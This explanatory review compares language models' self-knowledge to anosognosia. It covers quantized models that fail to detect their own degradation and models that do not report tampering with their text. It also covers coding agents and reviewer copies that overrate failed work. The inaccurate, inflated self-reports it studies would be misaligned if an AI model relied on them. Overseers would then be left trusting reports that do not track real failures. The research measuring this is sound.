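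The 0.82 is probably too high because it depends partly on the Frontal Assessment Battery, whose correlation with the AQ-D may have little to do with awareness. Without that test, the estimate falls to 0.63. Small samples also make the correction unstable. If the discrepancies' true average correlation were 0.15 instead of 0.24, the corrected figure would be 1.04, but a correlation can't exceed 1.

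Spearman's formula also assumes that the two measures' errors are independent. The CIRS and the AQ-D correlated at 0.61, and the correction raises this to 0.71. But if the original correlation is already too high because both measures rely partly on the same caregiver, the correction inflates it further.

Noise is a less likely explanation for Hannesdottir and Morris's finding that performance discrepancies were unrelated to the other methods. In their sample of 92, a correlation that misses the usual threshold for significance is below about 0.21. Correcting for unreliability would raise it to no more than about 0.46, even with the low reliability of 0.24 for the performance discrepancy and 0.80 for the questionnaire.

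## Asking a degraded language model about its impairment

Researchers can deliberately damage a language model, keep an intact copy and ask both the same questions. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata did this in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, taking the design and name from research on stroke patients. Clinicians can't give a person a stroke to test whether she notices it. The closest they come is the brief paralysis that a barbiturate injection causes before epilepsy surgery.

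### Quantization as an induced deficit

A language model computes its answers from billions of stored numbers called weights, which usually take 16 bits each. Quantization stores them in fewer bits, often 8 or 4, which saves memory but makes them less exact. *Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) describes the simplest method, round-to-nearest, which splits the weights into small groups and rounds each weight to a multiple of a fixed step. With 4 bits, the step is a seventh of the largest weight in the group. If that weight is 0.70, the step is 0.10, so a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.20 and one of 0.04 becomes 0. With 8 bits, the step is 18 times finer, and 0.23 becomes 0.2315.

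Izawa and colleagues quantized four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters to 8 bits and 4 bits. They used round-to-nearest and two methods, GPTQ and AWQ, that use sample text to limit the errors. They knew which versions were quantized but had to measure how much harm this did. The table shows the percentage scores of the intact and 4-bit versions on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

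| Model | Intact (16-bit) | 4-bit, GPTQ | 4-bit, AWQ | 4-bit, round-to-nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.6 | 61.3 | 61.1 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0 | 42.7 | 42.9 | 40.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.2 | 62.4 | 39.7 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.1 | 67.8 | 66.6 | 25.8 |

At 8 bits, Gemma with AWQ lost 18.8 points, but every other version scored within half a point of the original. At 4 bits, the losses ranged from almost nothing to more than half the score. They also depend on the test, since the version of Qwen3-32B that lost 43.3 points here lost only 3.9 on another benchmark.

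### The questions and the answers

The researchers asked each version whether anyone had modified it internally, whether its weights were quantized, and whether they were 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit. They wrote 240 prompts for each question by combining framings, instructions and orders of the answer options. A typical prompt told the model there was a 50% chance it had been modified, offered two lettered options, and asked for one letter and a short reason. Each version answered every prompt three times, with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

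Shuffling the options matters because language models often favour a particular letter. With two options in a fixed order, a model that always picked A could seem perfectly aware or perfectly unaware. With shuffled options, the same model would choose "quantized" half the time whatever its precision.

In a second condition, the prompt began with a benchmark question and the model's own answer to it. Izawa and colleagues took this idea from rehabilitation, where some patients with anosognosia became more aware of their paralysis after watching themselves on video. Showing the model its answer serves much the same purpose as the demonstration on the Bisiach scale.

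No model reported its state reliably, including the intact 16-bit versions. The 8-bit versions gave much the same answers as the 16-bit ones. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B reported quantization more often, while the answers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B hardly changed. The 4-bit versions' answers also varied widely with the quantization method, and the error margins were near 20%.

Seeing their own text did not consistently help the models, but the text probably gave them very little evidence of their impairment, unlike a video that shows a patient her arm isn't moving. When the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit text apart, it was right just under 40% of the time, against 33% by chance.

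Models often fail to report a problem even when the evidence is visible to them. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers altered models' answers while the models were still writing them. In all 19 models, the computed probabilities showed that the altered text was unexpected, yet almost none reported tampering. Those that mentioned something odd attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question, much as some patients blame a failed movement on a tired leg.

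### Why intact versions have to answer too

Examiners seldom need to ask a healthy person whether her arm is paralysed because they can predict her answer, but nobody can predict how an intact language model will answer a question about its weights. The prompts also gave equal odds and offered no "don't know" option, so a model with no information about its weights had to guess. A 16-bit version that answers "quantized" is therefore not comparable to a healthy person who insists that she is paralysed.

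*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) shows how badly an interview without intact controls can mislead. Ferrara altered the activations of eight models (the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes text) and asked each model whether its computation had changed. He asked the same question in "sham" runs, where he had altered nothing. Mistral-7B reported a change in 94.9% of the altered runs but also in 89.5% of the sham runs, so the altered runs alone would make it seem far more aware than the comparison supports. Qwen2.5-7B answered "no change" every time, which would look like complete anosognosia in the altered runs but would be correct in every sham run.

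Both models were close to chance at telling the two kinds of run apart. For yes-or-no answers, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two "yes" rates, which gives 0.53 for Mistral and exactly 0.50 for Qwen. In a larger set of 3,646 pairs of runs, Mistral's AUROC fell to 0.501.

Poon and Xu (2025), in *Building Self-Awareness of LLMs Over Weight Quantization*, had already asked models whether they were quantized, giving them worked examples in the prompt. Izawa and colleagues object that the examples leaked the answers and that the study had no chance-level baseline.

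### Other reasons for more "yes" answers

A rise in "yes" answers at 4 bits can have causes other than awareness, even with an intact version for comparison. Izawa and colleagues suggest that the differences among the 4-bit versions come from severe loss of performance. That explanation fits Qwen3-8B poorly, because it reported quantization more often at 4 bits although it lost the least performance of the four models. Qwen3-32B lost far more on average, but its answers hardly changed.

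A model might also answer "quantized" more often after quantization because its habit of picking one letter has grown stronger. Khan and colleagues found that a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, put 78% of its answers in position A after 4-bit rounding, whereas at 16 bits it had mildly favoured D. Suppose an intact model answers "quantized" 20% of the time, and its 4-bit version picks A on 60% of prompts regardless of content and otherwise answers as before. If "quantized" is option A half the time, the rate nearly doubles to 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38% without any awareness. Khan and colleagues found a much weaker effect in a model three times larger, so it may be small in models of 8 billion parameters or more. Researchers can check for it by swapping the options in each prompt and comparing the answers.

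Damage might also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, so researchers test for this by asking unrelated questions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a pattern representing a concept to a model's activations did not produce more "yes" answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answered with "no".

Easy control questions may not be enough, though. In a similar experiment in *Latent Introspection* (2026), the probability of "yes" moved by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers. On factual questions that the model often got wrong, it moved by up to 25.8 points, compared with at most 39.1 on questions about the model's own state. A model is likely to be uncertain when asked about bit-width, so the best controls are other questions on which it is uncertain. Izawa and colleagues asked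 three questions, all about the model's own state, so the answers can't rule out a general shift of this kind.

### Information in the activations

Quantization produced detectable differences in the models' activations, even though the models failed to report it. Izawa and colleagues gave the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions identical prompts and trained a classifier on the activations. The classifier identified the version almost perfectly from the first quantized layer onwards.

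The researchers then trained a small set of extra weights, shared by all three versions, to make each version state its own bit-width. Accuracy reached 100% on question wordings that the models had not seen in training. When the researchers repeated the training with three identical 16-bit copies, accuracy never rose above chance, so the models must have been using differences in their activations. But the skill did not carry over to other quantization methods. The 8-bit versions made with those methods all answered "16-bit", and accuracy fell steeply even when only the size of the weight groups changed. The models had learned to attach labels to particular patterns.

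*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports the same combination for a different kind of change, an activation pattern that earlier researchers had linked to pain. Classifiers could detect the pattern, and two smaller models learned to report it with training, but Qwen2.5-32B, without that training, named it in none of 2,880 trials.

Language models can report some disturbances to their activations without being trained to do so. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations for a single sentence, either by adding random noise or by setting some values to zero. They then asked the model whether anyone had disturbed the sentence. When nothing had been disturbed, no model answered yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest noise level, most answered yes at least 95.9% of the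 time. When asked instead a question whose answer was obviously no, such as whether the sentence was in French, no model answered yes more than 17.1% of the time.

Qwen3-32B was among the models that did well in that experiment, but its answers about quantization hardly changed when it was quantized to 4 bits. One possible reason is that the noise affected only one sentence, which the model could compare with the rest of the prompt, whereas quantization affects everything the model processes. Izawa and colleagues propose giving models a stored record of their unquantized state to compare with, which might help and would also test this explanation.

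### A deficit or a technical fact

A stroke patient has anosognosia if she doesn't know that her arm is paralysed, but not merely because she doesn't know which artery was blocked. Asking a model about its bit-width is more like asking the patient about the artery. If an 8-bit version of Qwen3-32B gives its bit-width as 16, the answer is wrong about how the weights are stored, but the model scores within 0.1 points of the original on MMLU-Pro, so it has hardly any deficit to be unaware of. Asking whether the model has been internally modified has the same problem, because a modification can be harmless.

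Asking the model to predict its score would come closer to the clinical question. Qwen3-32B scored 69% on MMLU-Pro when intact and about 26% after round-to-nearest quantization to 4 bits. If both versions predicted 69%, the 4-bit version would be overconfident by about 43 points, whether or not it could name its bit-width. If it predicted 26%, its prediction would reflect the deficit, even if it still claimed to have 16-bit weights. Izawa and colleagues did not ask for such predictions.

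### Confidence after quantization

Other researchers have come closer to this by measuring how quantization changes a model's confidence in its answers. Khan and colleagues gave two small models 1,200 four-option multiple-choice questions and used the probability each model gave to its chosen letter as its confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
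| Qwen3-0.6B, 16-bit | 49% | 68% | 18 points | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 4-bit | 35% | 68% | 33 points | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 3-bit | 25% | 77% | 51 points | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 16-bit | 67% | 91% | 24 points | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 4-bit | 62% | 90% | 28 points | 0.75 |

At 3 bits, the smaller model's accuracy was near chance, but its confidence was higher than before the damage. This resembles anosognosia much more than a wrong answer about bit-width does. By itself, the rise in overconfidence is weak evidence of lost insight, because falling accuracy alone can cause it, as with patients' discrepancy scores. But the AUROC also fell, so the model's confidence had become a worse guide to which of its answers were right.

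Part of the overconfidence comes from a tendency to choose the same answer letter. Khan and colleagues averaged the smaller 4-bit model's probabilities over four orders of the options, so that each option appeared equally often in the favoured position. Mean confidence fell to 39% and accuracy rose to 48%, so the model now looked underconfident.

Larger models show no single pattern. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, found that quantization usually changed confidence only slightly in models with about 3 to 7 billion parameters. When 4-bit quantization cut Llama-2-7B's accuracy at detecting toxic comments by 14%, its confidence fell by 13%. On a test of physical common sense, its confidence fell by 11% without a comparable loss of accuracy.

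Confidence can also become less informative even when accuracy barely changes. Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, had a model with 2 billion parameters identify food in photographs, many of them blurred or badly lit. Reducing the model's precision from 16 to 4 bits lowered its accuracy only from 90.4% to 88.8%, but the AUROC of its internal probabilities fell from 0.95 to 0.80. Ferdous also asked the model to state its confidence as a number. The 16-bit version gave one in 99% of its replies and the 4-bit version in only 64%, so many of the damaged model's self-reports were missing, as happens in interviews with patients who have aphasia.

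Milder quantization may do little harm of this kind. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, asked the same 3,000 trivia questions of a 16-bit version of Llama-3-8B and a version with roughly 5 bits per weight. The AUROC for each of four subject areas changed by at most 0.04, and their ranking by AUROC stayed the same. But their ranking by another measure, the M-ratio, was quite different in the two versions.

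## Coding agents that forecast their own success

An intact language model can also be wrong about what it can do. Programming is a good domain for testing self-predictions because researchers can check them against automated tests of the code, rather than relying on a relative's memory or an examiner's impression.

### A trained estimate of knowing

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied models that only answered questions. They trained models with up to 52 billion parameters to estimate, before answering a question, the probability of getting it right, and called this estimate P(IK), for "I know".

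The researchers had a model answer each trivia question 30 times. If it was right 20 times, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added an output that gave a probability for each question based on its text, then trained the model to fit these probabilities to the labels. The table shows the AUROC of the largest model's estimates on new questions.

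| Questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a story passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

A model trained only on trivia could therefore predict, somewhat better than chance, which Python functions it would write correctly. But its probabilities were poorly calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of question, and mostly too low. The estimates also changed with information in the prompt. The largest model estimated an 18% chance that it could correctly answer which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The estimate rose to 78% when the researchers put an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

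P(IK) differs from a patient's self-report because Kadavath and colleagues fitted it to known results, whereas a patient who predicts her word recall has had no such training. As the researchers themselves noted, P(IK) may also partly reflect how hard a question is for any model. Most later studies simply ask a model for a percentage.

### Forecasts before a single attempt

Barkan and colleagues had models predict their own success on 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They showed a model each task, told it not to solve the task, and asked how likely it was to succeed in a single attempt. They warned in the prompt that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake". The model attempted the task in a separate conversation.

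The researchers tested Llama models from Meta, GPT models from OpenAI and Claude models from Anthropic. They switched off hidden reasoning in the models that have it, because a model could otherwise have solved the task in its reasoning and then reported on the finished solution instead of making a forecast. The results may therefore not apply to the same models when they can reason first.

Even with this warning, all the models showed the overconfidence described earlier, although most had an AUROC above chance. The families differed in how these results changed with general ability, which the researchers measured with a set of other benchmarks:

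- Among the Llama and GPT models, neither overconfidence nor AUROC showed a trend.
- Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily with ability and AUROC appeared to rise, but most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

Falling overconfidence is weak evidence of better self-knowledge, because rising accuracy alone can cause it. The rise in AUROC is better evidence.

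### Nine contracts at a dollar each

In the second experiment, which used one-dollar rewards and penalties, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts, one after another. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It learned the result only if it accepted. All the earlier contracts, decisions and results stayed in the prompt.

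The researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Nine contracts can form 2⁹ = 512 patterns of solvable and unsolvable tasks, and the researchers used each pattern once. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the researchers had built the set, so they replaced some tasks for those two models. Half of the contracts were thus solvable for each model, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

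The profit depends on how many contracts of each kind a model accepts. For 100 contracts, 50 of them solvable, four invented policies would give these results:

| Policy | Solvable contracts accepted | Unsolvable contracts accepted | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 50 | 50 | $0 |
| Accept half at random | 25 | 25 | $0 |
| Accept the half with the highest forecasts | 35 | 15 | $20 |
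| Accept only what one can solve | 50 | 0 | $50 |

The first and third policies can belong to the same model, with the same forecasts and therefore the same AUROC. If its forecasts run from 60% to 95%, it will accept every task when it requires only a 50% chance of success. If it requires 80%, it might accept only the better half of the tasks and earn $20. Caution alone would not help a model whose forecasts contained no information, like the scattered predictions in the earlier example.

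This is largely what happened. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted most contracts at first but only about half by the fifth. Its profits rose, although its AUROC did not improve and its forecasts fell only a little. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more at the ninth contract than at the first, with only slight gains in AUROC. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model, and the AUROC of several smaller models fell.

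Every model's average forecast stayed above 50%, although half of the contracts were unsolvable. Unlike patients who forget a failed memory test, the models could still see every earlier result, so forgetting cannot explain their high forecasts. Some models may have had too few results to learn from, since they saw at most eight outcomes before deciding on the last of the nine contracts. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) describes a method that estimates confidence from a bank of past experience, and its estimates separated successes from failures better as the bank grew.

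Barkan and colleagues also tested whether the models' decisions matched their forecasts. Nearly all did, in that each model accepted contracts when its forecast chance of success was above some cut-off and declined them when it was below. At the cut-off, accepting and declining should be equally attractive, so a model that accepts only above 70% treats losing a dollar as 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.3 times as bad as gaining one is good. By this reasoning, every model was averse to risk.

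The high cut-offs might also arise because models discount their own forecasts. A model might forecast a 75% chance of success but decline the contract as if such forecasts came true only half the time. The prompt encouraged this by describing an earlier failure on an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence and a reason to be more careful. We can't tell from the choices alone how much of the caution comes from dislike of losses and how much from discounting. If discounting is part of the cause, the decisions show more awareness than the forecasts do, as when a patient says that her left arm is fine but picks up a tray as if only the right one worked.

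### Estimates from an agent at work

In the third experiment, the models worked as agents, running commands on a computer to try to solve 499 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified. Each problem in this benchmark requires changing a project's code to resolve a reported issue. After each command, the agent estimated its chance of eventually succeeding within its 70-command limit, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues for asking about eventual success rather than the latest step, because a long task can have many valid solutions and no single correct next action.

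The first estimate resembles a test of anticipatory awareness and the later ones resemble tests of emergent awareness, in the terms Crosson and colleagues introduced for patients. Barkan and colleagues expected the agents to improve as they learned more about each task, but most did not.

All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their AUROC rose during the early steps because they quickly became more confident on tasks they went on to solve. It then fell below its starting value because their confidence on tasks they would fail, which rose more slowly, kept rising until the gap closed. Several Sonnet models recovered much of the lost AUROC when they looked back at their submitted work.

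The OpenAI models did somewhat better, with AUROC improving during the task for all of them except GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning effort. AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first step for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning, but not for any of the other six models tested. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became substantially less overconfident. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than those that did not.

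### A separate copy as the judge

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) also compared estimates made before, during and after a task. The estimates came from a second copy of the same model with different instructions, not from the agent that did the work. Before the attempt, this copy could read the problem and the project's files. During the attempt, it read the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the agent's steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the proposed change to the code. It could never run the code or its tests.

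The researchers used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which requires changing an average of 107 lines across about four files, more than SWE-bench Verified requires. Each table cell gives the average predicted success rate, then the AUROC.

| Time of estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70%, 0.62 | 99%, 0.53 | 64%, 0.64 |
| After 25% of the steps | 67%, 0.53 | 87%, 0.49 | 58%, 0.62 |
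| After 50% | 63%, 0.51 | 80%, 0.64 | 37%, 0.52 |
| After 75% | 47%, 0.53 | 67%, 0.64 | 17%, 0.52 |
| Review of the finished work | 73%, 0.58 | 77%, 0.51 | 61%, 0.55 |
| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

When reviewing finished work, every model predicted more than twice its actual success rate. The errors were also mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the success estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for solved tasks were below 30%.

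#### Before and after the attempt

For all three models, estimates made before the attempt had a higher AUROC than those made after it, although the later estimates could draw on a complete solution. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution raises the reviewer's confidence. In one case, the copy of the model that had seen only the problem gave a 45% chance of success, because the agent would need to know an exact setting that it could not look up. The copy that reviewed the finished code change gave 82%, but the change failed.

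The evidence for a general difference between estimates made before and after the attempt is weak. The 95% confidence intervals overlap for both GPT-5.2-Codex (0.50 to 0.75 before, 0.46 to 0.70 after) and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.49 to 0.78 before, 0.42 to 0.67 after). The researchers point out that the difference is in the same direction for all three models, but this would happen one time in four if timing had no effect. It is safer to conclude that reading the solution did not clearly help.

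A patient who recalls three words out of ten in a memory test has heard herself say only three, whereas a code reviewer who can't run the code sees no comparable sign of failure. That difference may help explain why this result seems worse than the results for patients, who often recognise after a memory test that they did badly.

#### Doubts that did not track failure

Confidence fell as the work went on in 71% of the tasks for GPT-5.2-Codex and 97% for Claude Opus 4.5, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". Average confidence in attempts that later succeeded stayed within five percentage points of confidence in those that failed, so the drop is weak evidence that the agents were becoming aware of their own failures, even though most attempts did fail.

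Claude's estimates fell slightly more on tasks it solved (46 points) than on tasks it failed (38 points), which is the wrong direction. Gemini 3 Pro may be a partial exception, because its AUROC rose to 0.64 halfway through. With only 22 successes, though, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.78, so the improvement could be chance.

Claude's average estimate also went from 10 points too high halfway through to 10 points too low after 75% of the steps, so it must have been about right at some point in between. An examiner who measured only then might have concluded that Claude judged itself well, although it could barely tell its successes from its failures. When another copy of Claude then reviewed the finished work, the average estimate rose from 17% to 61%. The actual success rate was 27% throughout, so most of that rise must have come from what the copy read and how the researchers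 asked the question.

Wording and viewpoint could also explain why confidence fell here but rose among the Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment. Kaddour and colleagues told the monitoring copy to consider whether the agent showed signs of confusion, which invites doubt, while the agents in Barkan and colleagues' experiment were reporting on work they were still doing. The studies also used different models and tasks, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered.

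#### What a second copy can measure

The second copy has the same weights as the agent, and therefore largely the same knowledge and blind spots, but it has not done the work and sees only the record of it. A patient who tries to lift an arm, by contrast, observes her own attempt. The copy's estimate before the attempt comes closest to a self-prediction, because the agent has not yet done anything that the copy could have missed. When the copy reviews the agent's work, it is more like an informant who shares the patient's misconceptions.

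The three models share many of their forecasting errors. Before the attempts, all three models' estimates fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

Using separate copies helps rule out one explanation of overconfidence. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), which also found agents overconfident, suggests that an agent committed to an action tends to justify it rather than criticise it. The copies that gave estimates before the attempt had not committed to any action, yet their average predictions were still 35 to 77 points too high. Commitment may add to overconfidence, but it cannot be the main cause in this experiment.

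Kaddour and colleagues also tested whether models favour their own work, using 25 tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own solutions an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's solutions 91% and its own 72%. Both models therefore rated GPT's solutions about 20 points higher, and those solutions did succeed more often over the full 100 tasks. If GPT's solutions were better, or looked more convincing, that would explain both models' ratings without any self-preference.

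### Whether a bug-finding prompt adds information

Kaddour and colleagues then told the reviewing copy to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success, instead of asking it whether the solution was correct. Average predictions fell by 12 to 15 points, to 61% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 62% for Gemini 3 Pro and 47% for Claude Opus 4.5.

Every model had been overconfident, so any instruction that made it more pessimistic would have brought its average estimate closer to its actual success rate. The new prompt might have helped the reviewer find real faults, or it might only have lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions alike. To find out which, the researchers compared how far the estimates fell on solutions that worked and on solutions that failed. If the prompt helps the reviewer find real faults, the estimates should fall further on the failures.

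| Model | Fall on successes | Fall on failures | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-finding prompt did little more than lower all the estimates by about the same amount. The researchers got better calibration by rescaling the model's ordinary estimates to fit the known results. The calibration error, or average gap between stated probabilities and observed success rates, was 0.01 after rescaling and 0.30 with the bug-finding prompt. But rescaling left the AUROC at 0.58, so most of the rescaled estimates would have to lie fairly close to the overall success rate of 35%.

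For the other two models, the estimates fell more on failures than on successes. For example, one failed attempt was a one-line change that was supposed to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer traced the data further, found that a later function would drop the identifier, and gave it 25%.

Such cases may be common, but the experiment is too small to show that they are. The differences between successes and failures are not statistically significant for either model (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude). The bug-hunting reviewers also took an average of 23.4 steps, compared with 12.7 for the ordinary reviewers. Extra reading might help whatever the instructions, so a fair comparison would give the ordinary reviewers the same number of steps.

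Clinicians could use the same test after a treatment for unawareness. If a patient's self-ratings fall only for the abilities she has lost, she has probably learned something about her deficit. If they fall just as much for the abilities she still has, she may only have become more pessimistic.

### Models released later in 2026

In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026), two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen-3.8 27B, judged finished work by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. These judgements show whether newer models are better at the reviewer's task, although they are not self-predictions.

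The researchers compared asking directly for a percentage with a method that has the judge break success into separate claims. For a bug fix, the claims might be that the reported fault is gone and that nothing else has broken. The judge estimates the probability of each claim, and the method multiplies the results. The table gives the calibration error followed by the AUROC.

| Benchmark and success rate | Judge | Direct request | Claim by claim |
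|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, harder problems (73%) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.20, 0.57 | 0.16, 0.62 |
| | Qwen-3.8 27B | 0.18, 0.66 | 0.09, 0.57 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym, office software (39%) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.58, 0.50 | 0.24, 0.67 |
| | Qwen-3.8 27B | 0.49, 0.60 | 0.13, 0.62 |
| SkillsBench, long mixed tasks (49%) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.46, 0.54 | 0.22, 0.65 |
| | Qwen-3.8 27B | 0.41, 0.65 | 0.11, 0.65 |

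The problem evidently persisted in newer models. When asked directly, GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than chance at predicting its own success on the office tasks. Its calibration error was 0.58 and its success rate was 39%, so its forecasts of success must have averaged about 97%.

The claim-by-claim method improved calibration in every case, but multiplying the claims' probabilities automatically lowers the overall estimate. Five claims at 90% each give 0.9⁵ = 59%, even if the judge found no fault. AUROC shows whether the method did more than lower the estimates. For GPT-5.6 Sol, AUROC rose on all three benchmarks, so the separate claims seem to have added information. For Qwen-3.8 27B, AUROC hardly changed on two benchmarks and fell from 0.66 to 0.57 on SWE-bench Verified, where calibration error halved. Much of Qwen's improvement in calibration therefore looks like the effect of subtracting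 a constant, as seen with GPT-5.2-Codex.

#### Agents that find the answer at the end

Outside programming, some agents judge their own work much better once they have finished. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had agents state their confidence at every step while answering difficult research questions, mostly by searching the web. They tested Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6. Averaged over the models and three benchmarks, the AUROC was about 0.60 halfway through, still below 0.70 after 90% of the steps, and 0.85 at the end.

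Li and colleagues attribute the poor early estimates partly to changes of direction. In 87% of the runs on one of the benchmarks, the agent gave up on a line of search and tried another at least once. Confidence in an abandoned search is a poor guide to how the next one will turn out. After the last change of direction, the relationship between confidence and outcome grew steadily stronger.

The research agents' final estimates were much better than those of Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers, who did little better than chance. This is likely because research agents have better evidence of success. Finding a page that matches every clue in the question is good grounds for confidence, and not finding one is a reason for doubt, whereas code can look complete and still fail a hidden test. The research agents were also judging their own work, unlike the reviewers, so the comparison does not show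 the effect of task type alone.

#### Self-scores on finished programs

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had coding agents rebuild a program from a compiled copy and its documentation, without seeing the original code. The agents then estimated their own score from 0 to 100, without access to the tests that would determine it.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by an average of 20 points, and their self-scores had little relation to their results. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, sometimes giving scores in the mid-90s to programs that passed fewer than half of the tests. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. For example, it gave 86 to each of two programs that scored 99.5 and 96.7.

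Opus 5 may look modest mainly because it is good at the task. It scored 96.8% on these programs, compared with 82.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had almost no room to overestimate its average. An agent that always gave itself 86% would underrate itself by about 11 points if it scored as well as Opus 5, but overrate itself if it did poorly. The results for one program, the PHP language, fit this explanation. The two agents scored 7% and 14.5% on it but both guessed around 70%, so they had detected a problem but underestimated its size.

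The agents' forecasts of their own working time show the same difficulty. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both predicted roughly an hour and a half for most programs. When one program took ten times as long as another, the forecast was typically only 1.7 times as long for Opus 4.8 and 1.5 times for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8's average forecast of 99 minutes was close to its actual average of 85 because its usual guess happened to match its usual working time. GPT-5.5 predicted 72 minutes on average and took 17.5.

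## Whether a model predicts itself or the difficulty of the task

Most of the models that Barkan and colleagues tested predicted better than chance which programming tasks they would solve. A model can do this without any information about its own abilities, because some tasks are hard for every model. A forecaster who recognises those tasks will tend to predict a lower chance of success on the tasks that any particular model fails.

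Suppose a test has 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, and every model solves 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones. A forecaster that predicts an 80% chance of success on each easy task and 20% on each hard one is perfectly calibrated and has no overconfidence. A randomly chosen success has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure 64% of the time and ties with it 32% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80. The forecaster would score the same for any of the models, including one it had never encountered.

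Patients' predictions have the same weakness. A woman who expects to remember three random digits but not twenty is right, but almost anyone could correctly predict the same about themselves.

### Overconfidence and the pass rate

Overconfidence also depends on how many tasks a model solves, which may explain why Claude Opus 5's estimates for its finished programs seemed modest. The table compares the gaps measured in Kaddour and colleagues' coding experiment with how overconfident each model would look, given its pass rate there, if it always answered 70%.

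| Model | Pass rate | Gap if it always said 70% | Measured gap before the attempt | Measured gap when reviewing the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 35 points | 35 points | 38 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 48 points | 77 points | 55 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 43 points | 37 points | 34 points |

The constant answer has an AUROC of 0.5 for all three models, but it would make Gemini look 13 points more overconfident than GPT-5.2-Codex only because Gemini solved fewer tasks. Overconfidence is therefore a poor way to compare self-knowledge between models or benchmarks unless their pass rates are similar.

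### Difficulty that models share

A forecaster without self-knowledge can predict a model's results more accurately if models tend to fail at the same things. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, two of them were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. Some of this agreement is due to chance, since two models that were each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% of questions even if their errors were unrelated.

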